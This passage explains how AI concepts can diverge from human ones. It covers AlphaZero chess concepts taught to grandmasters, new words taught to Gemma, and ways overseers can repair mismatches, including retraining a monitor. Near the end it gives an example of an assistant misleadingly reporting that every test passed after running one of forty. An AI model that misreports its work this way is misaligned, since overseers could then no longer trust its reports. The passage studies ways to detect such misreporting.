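A model may classify things differently because it knows something that its overseers don't. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such knowledge in chess. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that separated the plans it chose from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if positions that illustrated it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero play similar positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped the 27.1% of the remaining patterns that human games could explain at least as well as AlphaZero's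 own games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
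| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters' results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because eight gains and two declines with a net gain of 11 puzzles would give a standard error of at least about 0.3. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other puzzles, so some of the gain may come from learning to expect strange moves. The researchers did make this comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from the concept puzzles.

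In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it to the same square one turn later, after using it to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king. That weakness made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which normally breaks a basic principle of chess. A program trained to value pieces as people do might never have found the plan.

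Forcing a model to use human concepts could therefore make it less capable, though not always. The image models that AligNet brought closer to human judgments also did better on several other tests. The difference may be that people are good at recognising animals, so their groupings are worth copying, whereas AlphaZero plays chess better than any person. Overseers have good reason to insist that a model agree with them about what the words in their rules mean, but less reason to insist on agreement about every concept it uses to find a chess move or a drug.

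### New words for machine concepts

Even after the teaching, Schut and colleagues could describe the chess concepts only roughly. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words for such concepts, because they would read the human meaning into an existing word. They would call the sentiment neuron's concept something like "sentiment-M" to mark it as the machine's.

They also propose teaching a model a new word by adding it to the model's vocabulary and using it in requests, paired with examples of good and bad responses. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent. In one experiment, a Gemma model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It said 5 or 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number, while ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. A new word for "diverse" made its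 guesses much more varied.

The method can also work in the other direction. The researchers trained a word on the responses that Gemma scored highest and lowest. When they asked Gemma for an extremely "good" answer in this sense, it scored its own responses 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for an extremely "not good" answer, the average was 3.2, and Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe. So Gemma seems to give refusals low scores, which is useful to know before using its scores to train another model.

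*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* adds a check on whether a model can explain such a word. In this "plug-in evaluation", researchers replace the new word with the model's explanation and see whether the behaviour stays the same. When they replaced one invented word with "lack" and asked Gemma for a "lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. That is 65% of the way to 1.2 sentences, the average length of the examples that had taught Gemma the invented word. Asking for a "lack answer" also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

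Across seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average, and the model's longer explanations closed 83%. But for a word that made the model overuse "like", the explanation closed only 32%. An overseer could use the same check on any explanation a model gives of a term, without having to judge whether the explanation sounds sensible. However, the researchers chose these seven concepts themselves, and finding a word for a concept nobody has identified yet is harder.

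### Repairing a mismatch

Knowing where two interpretations differ helps in correcting a mismatch. According to Subramonyam and colleagues, two parties may start with different information, goals or experience. They may also reason differently from the same information, or lose something when they put a request into words. Their interpretations can then differ in which features they include, what values those features should have, how the features depend on one another, which limits apply and what takes priority.

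Their framework, Alignment Games, offers a set of "moves" for each kind of difference. In the quiz example, the system would first list what it takes "important" to mean. The teacher could delete word frequency from the list, ask the system to imagine what a student needs to solve a new problem, and give causes and effects more weight. This is more precise than asking for another question and hoping it's better.

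Alignment Games is a framework that has not been tested as a remedy. The researchers developed it from existing theories and more than 200 hours of discussion, then applied it to problems that users of three earlier systems had reported. They acknowledge that a concept mismatch may not have caused those problems, and that their sequences of moves may not be the best repair. The teacher should judge the repair by the next set of questions rather than by the interpretation the system displays.

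The easiest fix is to rewrite the rule, for example by telling the monitor to flag even a true statement, such as "Every test I ran passed", if it is meant to mislead.

If rewording fails, contrasting examples can show the model where the concept's boundary lies. The overseers could present the same statement twice with opposite labels, once after the assistant ran one of forty tests and once after it ran all forty. Because the words are identical, the model can't separate the two by tone or vocabulary. Pairs that also differ in length or subject might teach it another neighbouring concept.

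Retraining makes sense when a model must apply the concept in many tasks without a reminder, or keeps making the same error despite clear instructions. But it can also change behaviour that was already satisfactory. Teaching the model a new word is milder because it affects the model's behaviour only when someone uses the word.

Sometimes the overseers should learn from the model. If the brain-scan tool flagged scans that radiologists considered normal, and those patients were later found to have had small bleeds, the radiologists would have good reason to study the flagged scans, as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. The later diagnoses are essential because learning to agree with the tool helps only if the tool is right.

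Overseers can also narrow the model's task, which works even if nobody understands the mismatch. The company could let its monitor handle outright lies and have people check a sample of everything else, or take away the office assistant's access to other people's calendars. These restrictions mean more human work or a less useful assistant.

Overseers need to test whichever repair they choose on new cases of the disputed kind and on cases the model used to get right. Suppose the repaired monitor catches 55 of the 60 misleading truths in the March reports but also flags 200 honest summaries, because any summary leaves something out. Its concept of deception is now too broad instead of too narrow, and overseers who have to read 200 false alarms may start to ignore the correct ones.
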